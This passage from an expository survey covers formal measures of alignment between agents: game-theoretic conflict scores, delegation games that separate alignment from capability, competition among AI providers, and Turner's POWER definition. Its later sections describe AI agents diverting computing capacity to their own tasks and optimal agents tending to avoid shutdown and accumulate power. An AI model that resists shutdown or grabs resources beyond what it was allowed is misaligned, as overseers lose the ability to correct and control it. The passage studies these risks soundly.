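The score also depends on the units, as any sum of utilities does. Multiplying B's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten changes it from −4 to −5, and multiplying both players' payoffs by ten changes it to −40. Stavrianos and Turner acknowledged that unlikely outcomes can distort the score too, and they did not present it as the only correct measure. If the game had one more outcome, in which A gets 1,000 and B loses 1,000, the best joint welfare would still be 6, but the sum of separate bests would rise to 1,005 and the score would fall to −999,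 even if B could always prevent that outcome.

The proposal from jonasmoss compares what the players attain with the two extremes:

(attained − lowest joint welfare) / (sum of separate bests − lowest joint welfare).

The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0 at its equilibrium, where both players defect, and 0.5 when both cooperate. The equilibrium of the rearranged game scores 0.5, so this measure separates the two games. But a low score can reflect either opposed interests or bad coordination. The two agents in the common-interest game want the same thing, yet they score only 0.1 if they settle on the worse option.

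*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) instead measures how much weight players would have to give total welfare for a welfare-maximising outcome to become a Nash equilibrium. It adds s times total welfare to each player's payoff, and the selfishness level is the smallest s that achieves this. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating against a cooperator then gives a player 3 + 6s and defecting gives 5 + 5s, so the selfishness level is 2. In the rearranged game it is 0, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium.

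The paper also works out a Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, in which each cooperator pays a cost c and gives a benefit b to every other player. Its selfishness level is c / (b(n − 1) − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, the level is 1 for two players and about 0.06 for ten. Players need less concern for the group in larger games because each act of cooperation helps more people.

However, a selfishness level of 0 doesn't guarantee a good result. Chicken has a level of 0 because total welfare is already at its maximum of 6 when one player presses and the other yields. The players may still collide.

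### How well one player serves another

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a score for the effect of one player's behaviour on another. Fix what A does. Then B's alignment with A is

One way to measure how far B acts in A's interests is to calculate (what A gets − the least B could have given A) / (the most B could have given A − the least B could have given A).

If A and B play mixed strategies, the formula uses A's expected utility. The score is 1 if B did as much for A as it could and 0 if B did as little as it could. Rescaling A's utilities doesn't affect the score, because the formula takes differences and divides by a range. B's alignment with A can differ from A's alignment with B.

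In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scores 0 when it defects and 1 when it cooperates, whatever the other does. In the rearranged game, both players get 3 at equilibrium, which is the best joint outcome. B scores 1 with respect to A, since B's other action would have cut A's payoff to 1. More surprisingly, A scores 0 with respect to B, meaning that it did the worst it could for B, since A's other action would have given B 5.

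The main objection was that the formula leaves out B's own utility function. A critic argued that the score describes whether an action was good for A, whereas alignment is a property of agents or incentives. When people ask whether a powerful AI system is aligned with them, they want to know how it will tend to act across a wide range of situations. One could address this by treating everything the system ever does as a single game and its whole program as its strategy. But a high score would then mean little more than that the system's behaviour has high expected utility for people, and the critic thought this could be said without a new formalism.

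Turner thought the missing utility function was the proposal's main strength, because the score can then apply to players who don't maximise their own payoffs. B can therefore be perfectly aligned with A even in a zero-sum game, by losing on purpose. Another participant found this hard to accept, because if B systematically does the opposite of what it wants, it becomes unclear what "wants" means.

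Another version of Kosoy's proposal takes B's utility into account by requiring B's strategy to be a best response. B then scores 0 in a zero-sum game and 1 in a common-interest game, at least when its choice makes a difference to A. This addresses the complaint about incentives fairly well, but a best-responding player in the Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0, the same as in matching pennies, even though only the Prisoner's Dilemma has an outcome that both players prefer to the equilibrium.

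The formula can also leave the score undefined. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, A shows heads half the time and has an expected utility of zero whatever B does, so the score is 0/0. Kosoy suggested letting B move after seeing A's choice. B can then win or lose at will, and a B that wants to win scores 0. For cases where B has no influence on A at all, someone suggested setting the score to 1, because B can't act against A. The reply was that B can't help A either, so 0 would be equally justified, and that it is better to leave the score undefined.

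### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

Instead of giving a game one score, Adam and Ehud Kalai split it in two. If A and B now stand for the two players' payoff tables, then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The left-hand part is a common-interest game in which both players get the average of their payoffs. The right-hand part is a zero-sum game in which the player with the higher payoff gains half the difference between the payoffs and the other player loses the same amount. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the left-hand part gives each player 3 when both cooperate, 2.5 when only one defects and 1 when both defect. The right-hand part moves 2.5 from a lone cooperator to a lone defector and is zero otherwise.

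This split explains the correlation of −0.69. After centring, the squares of the four shared payoffs add up to 2.25, and those of the opposed payoffs to 12.5. When the players' utility vectors have equal lengths, as here, the correlation is the difference between these two sums divided by their total: (2.25 − 12.5)/(2.25 + 12.5) = −0.69. So k measures how much of the variation in payoffs is shared and how much is opposed.

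Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the two parts to calculate the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value. It is meant for players who can make binding agreements and pay each other. Each player's value is the best outcome of the shared part plus what that player can guarantee itself in the opposed part. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and if they go to the same place they split the customers. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100.

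They would earn more in total, $680, if vendor 1 had the beach to itself and made $600 while vendor 2 made $80 at the airport. The shared part is then worth half of that, $340, to each. In the opposed part, vendor 1 can guarantee itself $100 at vendor 2's expense. The coco value is therefore $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2, which they can reach if vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160. Each ends up $140 better off than without an agreement. One could hardly tell from the correlation between their payoffs, which is −0.04, that an agreement could raise their joint income by 70 per cent.

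Unlike the correlation, the coco value can depend on who controls which outcome. In the Sacrifice game it is $1 each, because the player with the choice makes the sacrifice in return for $2. If the other player had the choice, the values would be −$1 and $3, because that player could impose the sacrifice without paying for it. But the Prisoner's Dilemma and its rearranged version both have a coco value of (3, 3). Agents that can make binding agreements and pay each other would do equally well in either game, so the arrangement of the cells lowers their payoffs only when they can't.

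Those conditions are demanding. The Kalais assume that players value money linearly, so a dollar is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor. One can split a game with more than two players the same way, but the guarantee in the opposed part exists only when there are two players.

A different split is based on what players gain by changing their own actions. In a *potential game*, whenever one player switches action, its gain equals the rise in a single function shared by all players. In a *harmonic game*, whenever one player considers moving towards an action, some other player has a reason to move away from the result. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) explains that every game is the sum of a potential part, where interests are aligned, and a harmonic part, where they are opposed. According to *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), common-interest games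 are closely related to potential games, and zero-sum games to harmonic ones. The match isn't exact, and the paper gives an example of a zero-sum game that is also a potential game.

This split favours the Prisoner's Dilemma over the rearranged game, even though it depends on what each player can change. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a potential game. If a function is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do, each player's gain from defecting equals the rise in the function. No such function exists for the rearranged game. If play moves round the table from top left to bottom left, bottom right, top right and back, the players who move gain −3, −5, −4 and 2. These gains add up to −10, but they would have to add up to zero to match a function that returns to its starting value.

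By this standard, the game that ends at (1, 1) is fully aligned and the game that ends at (3, 3) is partly anti-aligned. "Aligned" here means that all the players' moves increase the same function. Two defectors both increase that function, but they make each other worse off by doing so.

### Conflict of interest in bargaining

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a much older measure, for bargaining, in his book *Conflict of Interest* (1970). The disagreement point is what the two sides get if they fail to agree. Each side could demand anything from its payoff at that point up to the best it could hope for. Axelrod's measure is the proportion of possible pairs of demands that the sides cannot satisfy together.

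Suppose our two agents have 100 hours to divide, get nothing without a deal, and value every hour equally. Half of all pairs of demands add up to more than 100 hours, so the conflict of interest is 0.5. If instead the first few hours are the most useful, so that each agent's utility is the square root of its share, an even split gives each agent 71 per cent of its maximum utility, and the conflict of interest falls to about 0.21. The measure is a ratio of areas, so rescaling either agent's utilities doesn't change it.

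Axelrod expected more conflict of interest to make conflictful behaviour more likely. Malouf and Roth (1981) tested his measure in an experiment, reported in *Disagreement in Bargaining*. The measure was a good predictor of how long bargainers took to agree, but not of how often they failed to agree, which matters more to anyone worried about damaging conflict.

Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, argued that Axelrod's measure gives too much weight to payoffs that no player can realistically hope to get. His example is a game with equilibria worth (4, 3) and (3, 4), where the players get (1, 2) if both hold out. The measure for this game is 1/6. Hausken then gave each player a third action, which adds outcomes where player 1 gets 6 or player 2 gets 5. The measure rises to 2/3, even though none of the new outcomes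 is an equilibrium.

Hausken also thought that Axelrod had the effect of the disagreement point backwards. Axelrod's measure rises as a player loses less by holding out, but Hausken argued that conflict should then become rarer. If player 2 loses nothing by holding out, player 1 can see that player 2 will do so, and gives way.

In Chicken, Axelrod's measure is (4 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.64 if only the two pure equilibria count as possible settlements. If a collision gives each player −5 instead of 0, the measure falls to 0.16. The probability of a collision in the mixed equilibrium also falls, from 44 per cent to about 6 per cent, so Axelrod's view fits better here. Hausken's argument is more convincing when only one side's loss from holding out becomes small, because it is then clear who will yield.

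### Misalignment in a population

All of these measures need a payoff table, which is hard to write down for a large mixture of people and AI systems. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, start from goals instead. They divide life into *problem areas*, such as grocery shopping, and give each agent at most one goal in each. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two agents drawn at random hold conflicting goals. If all the goals exclude each other, it is

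Σ 2·n_g·n_h / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of agents, n_g and n_h are the numbers holding goals g and h, and the sum runs over all pairs of different goals. For 1,000 agents split evenly between two goals, this is almost exactly 0.5. With k equally popular goals it approaches (k − 1)/k as the population grows. Two agents on their own with opposite goals score 1, so scores for small and large groups are not directly comparable.

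Goals can also conflict partially. Each pair of goals then has a conflict level c between 0 and 1, and each agent gives the problem area a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it cares about it. A pair of agents contributes c·√(w₁w₂), and the area's misalignment score is the average over all pairs. Overall misalignment is the average of these scores across problem areas.

One of their case studies has three agents: a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's AI recommender system. When the shopper orders groceries, every pair has a conflict level of 0.1, because all three benefit from a quick, familiar order. Late at night, the recommender steers the same shopper towards clearance holiday items that the shopper will regret buying. For these household goods, the shopper wants to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer wants to move stock and the recommender maximises the value of the basket. Their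 weights are 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. The calculation runs as follows:

| Pair | Conflict level | √(w₁w₂) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper and retailer | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Shopper and recommender | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42, compared with 0.09 for groceries, and the overall score is 0.26. The same agents can be close allies in one area and opponents in another, which a single angle between two arrows can't capture. But Kierans and colleagues assigned the conflict levels and weights themselves, so the case study illustrates the formula rather than measuring a real shop.

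Averaging over areas can also hide the conflict that matters most. Their other case study covers eight problem areas for a self-driving car and a pedestrian, from hitting the pedestrian to running a stop sign. If we assume the two are in full conflict in every area, pedestrian collisions score 0.70 by their formula. The average over all eight areas is only 0.21, because the pedestrian cares little about most of the others.

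The formula also selects each agent with equal probability and doesn't include the actions available to them. A retailer that can reprogram the recommender therefore counts no more than a shopper who can only accept or ignore its suggestions.

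## Delegation games and the split between alignment and capability

A delegation game has two payoff tables for one set of actions. The first lists what each outcome is worth to the agents, who choose the actions, and the second lists what it is worth to their principals, who only receive the results. Sourbut and colleagues designed the model to separate problems of *control*, in which an agent does not do what its principal would want, from problems of *cooperation*, in which the agents work badly together. Either problem can come from the agents' goals or from their competence, so the model has four measures, one for each combination.

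Their running example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the autobahn or a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers value the roads differently:

| First car, second car | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
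| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has both cars on it, with an average welfare of 3. If the cars took different roads, they would average 4, the *maximal welfare*. The *ideal welfare* is 6, which they would average if each could somehow have the autobahn to itself. (These are the two upper terms in Stavrianos and Turner's inequalities, averaged instead of summed.)

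Both passengers like the third row best, where the first travels by the sea and the second on the autobahn, so they are not in conflict. But their cars produce the first row, which gives each passenger half as much.

### Alignment as an angle

Before comparing an agent with its principal, Sourbut and colleagues normalise both utility functions by subtracting a constant c and dividing by a size m, which they measure with a norm, a mathematical rule for the length of a vector. Their experiments use the average payoff for c and the ordinary Euclidean length for m. Every utility function then becomes an arrow of length 1, and two functions become the same arrow exactly when they describe the same preferences. If v is the agent's arrow and v̂ the principal's, their *individual alignment* is

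IA = 1 − ½‖v̂ − v‖.

Two arrows of length 1 at an angle θ have tips 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so

IA = 1 − sin(θ/2) = 1 − √((1 − k)/2),

where k is the cosine, or equivalently the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. The angle of the vector model is therefore already inside the delegation game. The scale is different, though. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0, but unrelated preferences (k = 0) score 0.29, and a correlation as high as 0.9 scores only 0.78.

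Other norms are possible, provided they are *strictly convex*, which roughly means that their unit circle has no flat sides. The largest-entry norm, which takes a vector's biggest entry as its length, is not strictly convex. Under it, the preferences (−1, 0, 1) are as far from (1, 1, −1) as from their opposite, (1, 0, −1), so some agents would count as completely misaligned with principals they partly agree with.

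The modeller also has to decide how much weight each outcome gets. Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight, rather than counting only those that might occur in equilibrium. They argue that two players' disagreement does not depend on how the game turns out. They also want alignment to be independent of capability, and capability affects which outcomes occur. Weighting every outcome leaves their measure open to Turner's objection about outcomes that no sensible player would reach.

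*Collective alignment* compares each agent with an imaginary agent that wants only to maximise the group's welfare:

CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ/Σmⱼ)·‖μ − vᵢ‖, where μ = Σ mᵢvᵢ / Σ mᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the length of agent i's arrow before normalisation. With two agents and the Euclidean norm, the formula simplifies to

CA = 1 − 4s(1 − s)·sin(θ/2),

where s is the first agent's share of the combined length. If the lengths are equal, this is 1 − sin(θ/2) again. But suppose two agents have exactly opposite preferences and one agent's arrow is nine times as long. Their collective alignment is then 0.64, because the group's total welfare almost coincides with what the first agent wants.

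An arrow's length in this model represents how strong an agent's preferences are, whereas in Sourbut's earlier picture it represented power. An agent with a long arrow has a large weight in the welfare sum, but it may have no control over the outcome.

### Capability as the share of what was attainable

An agent's *individual capability* depends on how well it responds to the others. Holding the other agents' behaviour fixed, it is

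IC = (what the agent gets − the least it could have got) / (the most it could have got − the least it could have got).

This measure uses the same ratio as Kosoy's score for how well one player serves another, but applies it to the agent's own payoff. An agent that best-responds scores 1. The measure doesn't distinguish an agent that miscalculates from one that stops searching once it finds something good enough.

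*Collective capability* measures how far the agents get beyond what self-interest alone would guarantee. Let w* be the maximal welfare and w₀ the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. Let w_ε be the lowest welfare that could result when each agent responds to the others as well as its individual capability implies. The agents have collective capability CC if they reach a welfare of at least

w_ε + CC·(w* − w₀).

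Agents may cooperate through communication, binding commitments, social norms or some other means, and the measure does not distinguish among these. This makes it general, but a high score shows that agents cooperated successfully without showing how. Sourbut and colleagues note that the only thing to do in a true Prisoner's Dilemma is defect. Agents that cooperate must therefore have some resource that the payoff table omits.

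Sourbut and colleagues set five conditions for the measures and proved that theirs meet them, with one qualification:

- Any combination of the four measures is possible.
- Individual alignment is 1 only for identical preferences and 0 only for opposite ones, and collective alignment is 1 only if all preferences are identical.
- Fully capable agents achieve their own maximal welfare, and if they are also aligned with their principals, the principals achieve theirs.
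- When collective alignment is 1, maximal welfare equals ideal welfare.
- Rewriting the utilities without changing the preferences does not change the individual measures, and the collective measures stay the same if the ranking of outcomes by welfare does too.

Perfect control and perfect cooperation guarantee the principals only a Pareto-efficient outcome. To guarantee maximal welfare, the agents' preferences must also have the same relative strengths as the principals', a requirement that Sourbut and colleagues call calibration. Suppose two principals value outcome X at 10 and 0, and outcome Y at 0 and 4. Each agent has the same preferences as its principal, but the second agent's numbers are five times larger, so it values Y at 20. Agents that maximise their own total choose Y, although the principals' total is higher at X.

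### Scoring the two cars

Each car's payoffs average 2.75. Subtracting this average gives (0.25, 3.25, −0.75, −2.75) for the first car and (0.25, −0.75, 3.25, −2.75) for the second, in the order of the table's rows. The correlation between these two vectors is 2.75/18.75, or 0.15, which corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees. Collective alignment is therefore 1 − sin(41°), or about 0.35. The first car's correlation with its passenger is −0.16, and its individual alignment is 0.24. For the second car, the figures are 0.98 and 0.90.

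The appendix has slightly different scores: 1/3 for collective alignment, and 1/3 and 5/6 for the two cars' individual alignment. Sourbut and colleagues used the largest-entry norm there because it produces cleaner numbers, although it isn't strictly convex. They also added the cars' utilities instead of averaging them, so equilibrium and maximal welfare are 6 and 8 rather than 3 and 4. The appendix also contains two slips. The formula for the constant c gives half the range of the payoffs, but the calculation correctly uses the midpoint. The ratios of the passengers' preference strengths to the cars' should be 1/3 and 1, but the appendix has them the other way round.

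The first car's low score points to the easiest fix, which is to replace that car with one that shares its passenger's preferences and leave the second car unchanged. The second car still takes the autobahn, the first now prefers the beachfront, and both passengers get their favourite outcome without anyone having to teach the cars to cooperate.

Improving cooperation alone is less reliable. Cars that maximised their joint welfare would take different roads but would be indifferent about which car took which. The passengers would average 5 if the first car took the beachfront and 3 if the second did. Sourbut and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, with individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5. The cars then average at least 3.5. When they average exactly 3.5, the passengers' average can be as low as 2.75 or as high as 4.56.

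### A bound on the principals' loss

The paper's main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare ŵ can fall below its maximum ŵ*:

ŵ* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n)·Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*·[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the possible loss from misaligned agents. Each agent's misalignment is weighted by m̂ᵢ, the strength of its principal's preferences. The number of principals is n. The constant K converts a distance between arrows into the largest gap that distance could produce at any single outcome. With the Euclidean norm, K = 1 is enough.

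The square brackets contain the agents' own loss of welfare. The first part, w₀ − w_ε, is the welfare they can lose through individual mistakes. The second is the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, minus whatever the agents recover through cooperation. Control over actions enters the calculation through this second part. The gap is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the earlier sections and 0 in the rearranged version, although both games have a collective alignment of 0.08.

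The factor r* converts the agents' utility into the principals' and lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios m̂ᵢ/mᵢ. The remainder R accounts for poor calibration. It can be made zero if all those ratios are equal or if the agents are perfectly aligned with each other.

Collective alignment has a bound of its own, on the gap between ideal and maximal welfare:

w₊ − w* ≤ (K·Σmᵢ/n)(1 − CA).

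For the two cars this gives 2.83, not far above the true gap of 2. The main theorem gives a much looser bound. Its first term is about 3.0 and the others add 1.3, for a total of 4.3. The passengers actually lose 2.5 and would lose only 3.5 in the worst row of the table, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome. A sharper value of K only lowers it to 3.9. The theorem is more useful for identifying the sources of loss than for predicting its size.

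### Perfect control with a bad equilibrium

Two of the paper's lemmas show why aligning each agent with its principal is not enough. The first uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the principals' payoffs are the same as their agents'. Both agents get 1 − x/2 if they cooperate and x/2 if they defect, where x is a small positive number. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, but mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With x = 0.02, the principals get 0.01 each, compared with 0.99 each if both agents cooperated.

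The second lemma uses the Traveller's Dilemma to rule out the agents' conflicting preferences as the explanation. They might seem to be the cause in the game above, where the correlation between the agents' preferences is close to zero. In a common version of the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, adds $2 for the traveller who made it and deducts $2 from the other. If both claim $100, both get $100. But either could get $101 by claiming $99, the other would then do better to claim $98, and the undercutting continues until both claim $2, which is the only equilibrium.

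The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so their correlation is 0.99 and their collective alignment is 0.92. In the vector model, they would count as near-perfect allies. They still lose $98 each, because each can always gain a little at the other's expense. If the maximum claim rises while the bonus stays at $2, collective alignment approaches 1 and the proportion lost approaches 100 per cent.

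Small mistakes can do just as much damage. Suppose two agents would get 1 each at the only equilibrium, but both end up at an option where each gets 0.009. If the most either could have got by changing only its own action was 0.010, and the least was 0, each has an individual capability of 0.9. Together they have lost more than 99 per cent of the available welfare. Sourbut and colleagues proved that such games exist for any level of individual error, however small, but they also point out that small errors do far less damage in many games. If every near-equilibrium lies close to a true one, the losses are small too.

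### Simulations, and why capability is hard to observe

Sourbut and colleagues checked these relationships on random games. They drew a random vector for each principal and rotated the vectors to produce the desired collective alignment, then did the same for each agent relative to its principal. In the main experiment, they held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth from 0 to 1. At each step they generated 25 games, each with about ten outcomes. For each game they averaged the principals' welfare over all outcomes compatible with the chosen capabilities.

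The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, and Sourbut and colleagues attributed this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser in those larger games and when the fixed measures were low. No agent learned or chose anything in these simulations, so they test how the definitions fit together, not how real AI systems behave. The simulations also exclude mixed strategies, because no known method finds all the approximate equilibria of a large game.

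A second experiment tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. In 100 random games of each size, ranging from 10 to 10,000 outcomes, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. For alignment, the observer compares the agent's and principal's payoffs at the outcomes in the sample. Capability requires a comparison with outcomes that the agents could have reached but didn't, and the observer may never see those if the agents' skill never changes. It is also hard to infer agents' individual skill from watching them only in groups, or their collective skill from watching them only alone.

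Sourbut and colleagues offer a partial solution for games without negative payoffs, if the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. The lowest welfare in the sample divided by the highest is then an upper limit on collective capability. But an observer who only saw both cars on the autobahn would calculate a limit of 1, even though their collective capability is 0. The comparison also makes alignment look somewhat easier to measure than it is, because the observer sees the agents' utilities directly, and those are the hardest thing to find out about a real AI system.

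The model gives each principal exactly one agent, and the principals never act. Later work relaxes both assumptions.

### One user and several misaligned AIs

Suppose a doctor consults several AI systems about treatments, each from a different drug company. Each system's objective combines the patient's health with sales of its maker's drugs, so none is aligned with the doctor. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) showed that she may still do almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system.

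The condition is that some combination of the providers' utilities, with no negative weights, comes close to hers:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε for every action she might take and every state of the world.

Here u is the doctor's utility, Uᵢ is provider i's, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, c is a constant, and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The doctor's arrow must lie between the providers' arrows. Suppose two companies each care twice as much about sales as about health, and one gains whatever sales the other loses. If the sales motive is unrelated to health, each company's arrow is 63 degrees from the doctor's and the two are 127 degrees apart. The sales motives cancel in the average, which points in her direction. Two companies whose arrows were both 63 degrees from hers on the same side would not help her, because her arrow would not lie between theirs.

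In the simplest version, the providers deploy their systems, and the doctor tries them all and then uses only the one that serves her best. The providers care about what she prescribes, not about whether she chooses them. Suppose that in equilibrium she does worse than she would with an aligned system. Any provider could then get her to use an aligned system by deploying one. Since this is an equilibrium, no provider wants to, so each likes the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. Any positively weighted average of their utilities is therefore also at least as high under the present outcome. One such average is within ε of her own utility, so she loses at most 2ε.

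The argument depends on providers responding to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor wants convictions, a defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, the largest share for which the judge would still acquit. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone. With full information, she would get 2.

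The researchers tested whether the condition is realistic by taking one language model's ratings of 1,000 moral scenarios as the user's utility and rewording the prompt to produce 100 imperfect AIs. The best weighted combination had about 52 per cent less error than the best single AI. For film ratings by real people, it had 71 to 75 per cent less error. A simple average did worse than the best single AI on the films, so the weights matter. In small simulated markets, the user's equilibrium utility never fell below the theoretical guarantee.

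These AIs were variants of one model with different prompts, and a real market has far fewer AIs. Collina and colleagues calculate how many AIs are enough if each is aligned on average but has independent random errors. With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their formula gives 415 AIs. *Utility Engineering* finds that more capable models have more similar preferences, so real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent. The theory also assumes that the user interprets everything she hears correctly and that providers cannot change their systems in response to her.

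With many users, the result depends on whether providers can treat them differently. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, proved that if providers can tailor a system to each user and a similar condition holds for each user, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned system that has only the information all providers share. If each provider must offer everyone the same system, there can be an equilibrium in which users learn nothing useful. A provider may withhold information that would help everybody because it dislikes what some users would do with it. A stricter condition rules this out under some further assumptions, but its approximation errors were about 40 per cent larger in opinion-survey data.

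Market discipline can also fail when misaligned agents endanger everyone at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents that may divert some of it to their own tasks. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing more valuable, and this price effect discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, and that risk reduces the return to honest production more than it reduces the agents' reward for diverting. The economy can then have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values and got a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence because the values are the models' guesses about systems like themselves.

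### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

Principals do act in one important way, by choosing which agent to deploy. The best choice often depends on what the other principals deploy, so choosing an agent is itself a game. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz analyse this earlier game and treat the agents' later interaction as a source of payoffs.

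In their example, two parties negotiate a contract through AI agents. The first chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second makes the same choice and also decides whether to give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Whatever the other party does, each does best by using the cheap model, and the second also does best by adding the tool. These choices give each party a payoff of 3.90. With two expensive models and no tool, the first would get 3.91 and the second 4.23.

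Aligning the agents better would not solve this problem, because the principals face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. A platform that hosts the negotiation could change the game by banning the tool. Both parties would still choose cheap models, but they would get 4.62 and 3.85. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, though the second party would lose slightly.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also built such a game from data on 13 language models bargaining with each other. When both principals chose freely, the only equilibrium paired two Claude models. Limiting them to Google's Gemini models raised total welfare by about 11 per cent, but only after the researchers removed one older Gemini model. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium that was worse than the unrestricted one. Recommending pairs of models, and giving principals vouchers if both followed the recommendation,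 raised welfare by about 30 per cent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original welfare. The researchers designed both interventions knowing the full payoff table, which a real platform would not have.

A principal likewise cannot pick the most capable agent without knowing the game. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open-weight models in five games and found only a weak correlation, 0.37, between a model's size and its payoff. The largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, came first in a game of competing producers but second to last in Chicken. The opponent matters too. Mammadli and colleagues tested several methods for choosing a model round by round against an unknown opponent. The most reliable, a simple algorithm that tries different models and increasingly favours those that have performed well,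 still did worse than using the best single model throughout.

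## Power as the ability to reach many goals

The vector model represents each agent's power as a length but doesn't explain what power consists of. Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their measure, written POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word, is the value an agent can expect to attain from its current position, averaged over many goals it might have.

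### POWER for one agent

The agent moves between the states of an environment, and a reward function R gives each state a number. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the full definition as

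POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is an average over reward functions from some chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the state it is already in. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, which stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can go to any of n places and stay there forever, and each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Its POWER is the expected value of the largest reward, which is n/(n + 1). This is 0.5 with one place to go, 0.67 with two and 0.9 with nine. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so an agent facing shutdown is like the agent with one place to go.

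Turner and colleagues proved that an agent with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, and that keeping options open is usually optimal. To define "most", they take a reward function, reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, and count how many versions favour each choice. For example, suppose an agent can shut down or enter a room with two places to stay, and the three end states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The best state is in the room in four of the six possible orders, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most versions.

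They also conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But the model behind their theorems has only one agent, so it can't represent harm to other agents.

### Why other agents complicate the definition

With one agent, V* is a single number because all optimal plans have the same value, but with several agents, the best that one can do depends on how the others act. Assuming that everyone plays a Nash equilibrium may still not give a single number, because a game can have several equilibria with different values. In the earlier game of Chicken, agent A gets 5 in one equilibrium, 1 in another and about 1.67 in the third.

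Turner first considered defining an agent's power as what it can get when all the others do their best to stop it. By that definition, A's power in Chicken would be 1. But the definition treats every other agent as an enemy, even those that would help. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), by Turner and Jacob Stavrianos, instead defines a player's power as how well it could do if the other players' strategies were held fixed.

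They use a *Bayesian game*, in which chance first gives each player a type, which here means a goal. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, but each player sees only its own type before choosing an action. Let σ be the strategies that all the players follow, and let fᵢ(t, a) be the reward that player i expects if it has type t and takes action a while the others follow σ. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E[maxₐ fᵢ(t, a)],

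where the average is over player i's possible types.

This avoids having to choose an equilibrium, because each set of strategies has its own POWER values. In Chicken, A's POWER is 5 if B yields and 1 if B presses. A player's own strategy doesn't enter the formula for its POWER, so playing badly doesn't lower it.

### The constant-sum theorem

In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome. A zero-sum game is the case where c is 0. Stavrianos and Turner proved that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if they are playing a Nash equilibrium. The proof has four steps:

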